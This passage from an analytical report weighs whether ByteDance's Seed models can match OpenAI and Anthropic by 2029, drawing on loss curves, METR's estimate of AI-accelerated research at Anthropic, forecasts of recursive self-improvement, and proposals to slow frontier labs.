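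The sevenfold increase in slope exaggerates how much OpenAI's progress has accelerated, because the flat part of the curve does not show a lot of earlier progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI made most of its progress through post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of ability.

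The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible.

A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), gives a more mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied the ideas it had saved up and then used spare computing power. Progress should slow once the backlog runs out, which would make Zhang's date easier to meet.

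gw's explanation fits the timing well and needs no new cause, so it is a good reason not to extend the steep line to 2029. It also suggests how quickly ByteDance might improve if it solved its own pre-training problems, except that ByteDance has no spare chips waiting.

Zhu said that the loss of Seed's models had also fallen fairly fast this year and that ByteDance hoped to catch up as soon as possible. This is weak evidence that the gap is closing. Seed's loss could have fallen quickly while OpenAI's fell faster, and a lab that is behind can make easy gains by adopting methods others have already found. To establish whether the gap is closing, Seed would have to test its models and a rival's on the same text, but OpenAI's test sample comes from its private code.

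### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The assumption that the leaders won't pull away is weakest if their own models are speeding up their research. The most direct evidence of this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

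METR's estimate of the speed-up is rough. It was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, as Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The 1.4 figure may be more useful here, because ByteDance has to catch the whole frontier. If the frontier moves at that pace, a follower 12 months behind would need to improve at about 1.85 times the old rate to catch up.

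METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a group that includes ByteDance.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply about the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Growth in ability comes partly from more computing power and partly from more efficient methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and a simple model gives them equal weight:

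rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, labour has to increase about four to nine times, which is the square of two to three. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring more people, no matter how many. If she is right, ByteDance's roughly 1,000 researchers and generous salaries are no substitute for strong AI tools. The best tools aren't officially available in mainland China, so ByteDance can't easily buy them. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier models. ByteDance can use Seed's own models or Moonshot's, but both are behind, so its researchers would get each speedup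 later than Anthropic's researchers would.

The public record gives less support for a general acceleration. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected histories of progress on seven optimisation problems, including training a small language model quickly and improving the chess program Stockfish. None showed a clear acceleration. An AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, but people had made jumps of that size before. By contrast, disclosed security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August.

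The contrast shows that AI can greatly speed up one kind of work without speeding up another. It doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, because labs have strong reasons to keep better training methods secret, and methods that help a huge model may not help in tiny public contests.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of posts, raises the stronger objection that Anthropic may simply have benefited later from the same advance that sped up OpenAI. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the account of OpenAI's speedup, finding that three of four measures of ability accelerated at about the time reasoning models arrived.

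Anthropic had also trailed on Epoch AI's index, so its jump might have been partly catching up, as Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring. Todd also suggested an unusually large increase in training compute, but that explanation now looks weaker because METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change.

On nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic is the best precedent for ByteDance's goal. It was behind OpenAI but improved faster and overtook it, so improving 1.3 times as fast as the leader is achievable. But Anthropic could buy the chips it needed, and its programming customers gave it the kind of feedback that Seed lacks. ByteDance has also been training reasoning models for more than a year and may already have had much of the one-off gain from doing so.

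### The case that Zhang is too cautious

Optimists argue that the lag is already short. In January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis told CNBC that Chinese models might be only months behind. Moonshot, a start-up with far less money than ByteDance, has since come within three points of Claude Fable 5. On this view, ByteDance should not need until 2029 to catch up, since it is considering $70 billion of capital spending in one year.

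A follower also has an easier job than a leader, because it knows which ideas worked. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, made this argument in January at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. When the moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would lead the world in three to five years (2029 to 2031), Yao said he thought the chance was quite high, because Chinese teams quickly reproduce any method once someone has discovered it.

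Others on the stage were more pessimistic. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at no more than 20% and considered even that optimistic. Tang Jie, a founder of Z AI, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Lin's 20% is not an estimate for Zhang's goal, because leading the world is harder than matching OpenAI and Anthropic. The speakers made their forecasts before most of the acceleration of 2026.

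The optimists' evidence shows that ByteDance could reach today's frontier well before 2029, but it gives less reason to expect ByteDance to match OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models at that time. A company that quickly reproduces a method is still behind by the time it takes to copy it, and Hassabis added that Chinese companies had yet to show they could innovate beyond the frontier. American officials have also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. If they are right, Moonshot's short lag is partly due to a method that ByteDance has refused to use.

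### The case that Zhang is too hopeful

Pessimists can accept everything Zhang reportedly said about data and still reject the date, because they expect the leaders to accelerate. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the findings similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help.) Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

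In that case, a three-year plan to collect data and train four generations of models would be far too slow, because ByteDance's rivals could make several years of progress while it finished one large training run. American export controls would also matter more, because a lab whose AI does the research could use extra chips to run more AI researchers.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the evidence for faster progress but is less sure that it will lead to further acceleration. Anthropic has doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strictest theories about bottlenecks. A shortage could still slow it later and keep the leaders from pulling far ahead, but limited chips would also make research difficult for ByteDance.

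The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year rests on one company's data, most of it redacted, and assumes that a recent trend will strengthen. A moderate acceleration is much better supported and would be enough to make parity by the end of 2029 unlikely. ByteDance is falling behind and would have to start catching up while its rivals were speeding up. The evidence fits 2029 better as the earliest date for parity than as the expected one.

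### Zhang's estimate as a message to staff

Some commentators see the date more as a way to manage employees' expectations than as a forecast. 田 thinks "able to compete" is meant to steady morale and "2029 or 2030" to cool short-term hopes, so that employees don't conclude from download figures and product launches that ByteDance has already caught up. He calls the leaders a moving target and says the date is not an order anyone must fulfil.

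If 田 is right, the date is a poor guide to what Zhang privately expects. He might have named a later year to take pressure off the staff, or an earlier one to keep good researchers from leaving for a rival.

Zhang has better information than any outsider because he can see Seed's loss curves and chip orders, but he lacks the same information about OpenAI and Anthropic, which ByteDance has misjudged before. The progress in coding surprised the company, and Zhu told the students that AI had gone from gold-medal scores at the mathematics Olympiad to solving the Riemann hypothesis in little more than a year, far faster than people had expected. When progress is this hard to predict, an estimate for 2029 needs a margin of error of years.

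### If products decide the contest

Another objection is that the date matters little. TMTPost's commentator suggests that the winner may be the company that fits AI into ordinary people's daily lives, rather than the one with slightly better test scores. In that case, ByteDance wouldn't have to reach the frontier first, as long as it got there in 2029 with its huge user base intact. Meanwhile, its video models, where it already competes for the lead, could bring in money from advertising, short dramas and online shops.

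ByteDance's finances give the goal some credibility. The state-run Global Times, citing Bloomberg and Chinese analysts, reported that its revenue grew 29% to about $200 billion in 2025 and its net profit grew 27% to $42 billion (Zhang Weilan, 2026, *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming's ascent to Asia's richest*). The analysts said Chinese technology companies had turned their strengths in distribution, data and user numbers into AI products. If most people can't tell the difference between the best model and one six months older, ByteDance could keep growing for years without matching Anthropic.

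The weak point is work that the older model can't do at all. A user may not notice a slightly worse answer about a restaurant, but a company will notice if one agent finishes a software project and another fails. Seed is weakest on such long tasks. 田 also notes that Zhang ignored ByteDance's share of Chinese users and measured its models against the international frontier. Commercial success may make Zhang's goal less urgent for the company, but it would not mean he had reached it.

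### How a slowdown would change the race

ByteDance could also catch up if the leading labs slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training runs. He also proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

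Four such waits of 90 days each would total about 12 months. If the leaders actually lost 12 months of progress by the end of 2029, they would make 25 months of progress in 37 months, and a follower 12 months behind could catch up by matching the leaders' old pace. If the leaders lost six months, the follower would need 1.16 times that pace, compared with 1.32 times if they lost none.

They would probably lose much less time than each full wait, since Amodei's proposal restricts what a new model may do, not all research. Engineers could keep collecting data and testing ideas with the older model. American legislation wouldn't bind ByteDance's training in China, though the company's use of American chips abroad would give Washington some influence.

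Pachocki has proposed a different kind of limit, in which each lab would agree not to go below a certain pre-training loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the leaders stopped at that limit and ByteDance kept improving at the leaders' former pace, it would reach the same loss 12 months later.

ByteDance might match OpenAI's pre-training loss in 2028 and still have a less capable model, because, as Kaplan explains, pre-training loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's agents might still be better at long tasks, for example. Lorica notes that labs held at a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the time to find better training methods for when the limit moved.

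It would help ByteDance even less if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed only their releases. If they kept their strongest models for internal use, Seed would appear to catch up on public rankings while the real gap stayed the same or grew.

American labs are also unlikely to accept a long delay while a Chinese competitor keeps going. Amodei has argued for strict chip controls since at least January 2025, partly to preserve the American lead. If a slowdown came with tighter controls on rented chips, ByteDance could lose the Malaysian cluster it hopes to use, which could delay it by more than the slowdown delayed the leaders.
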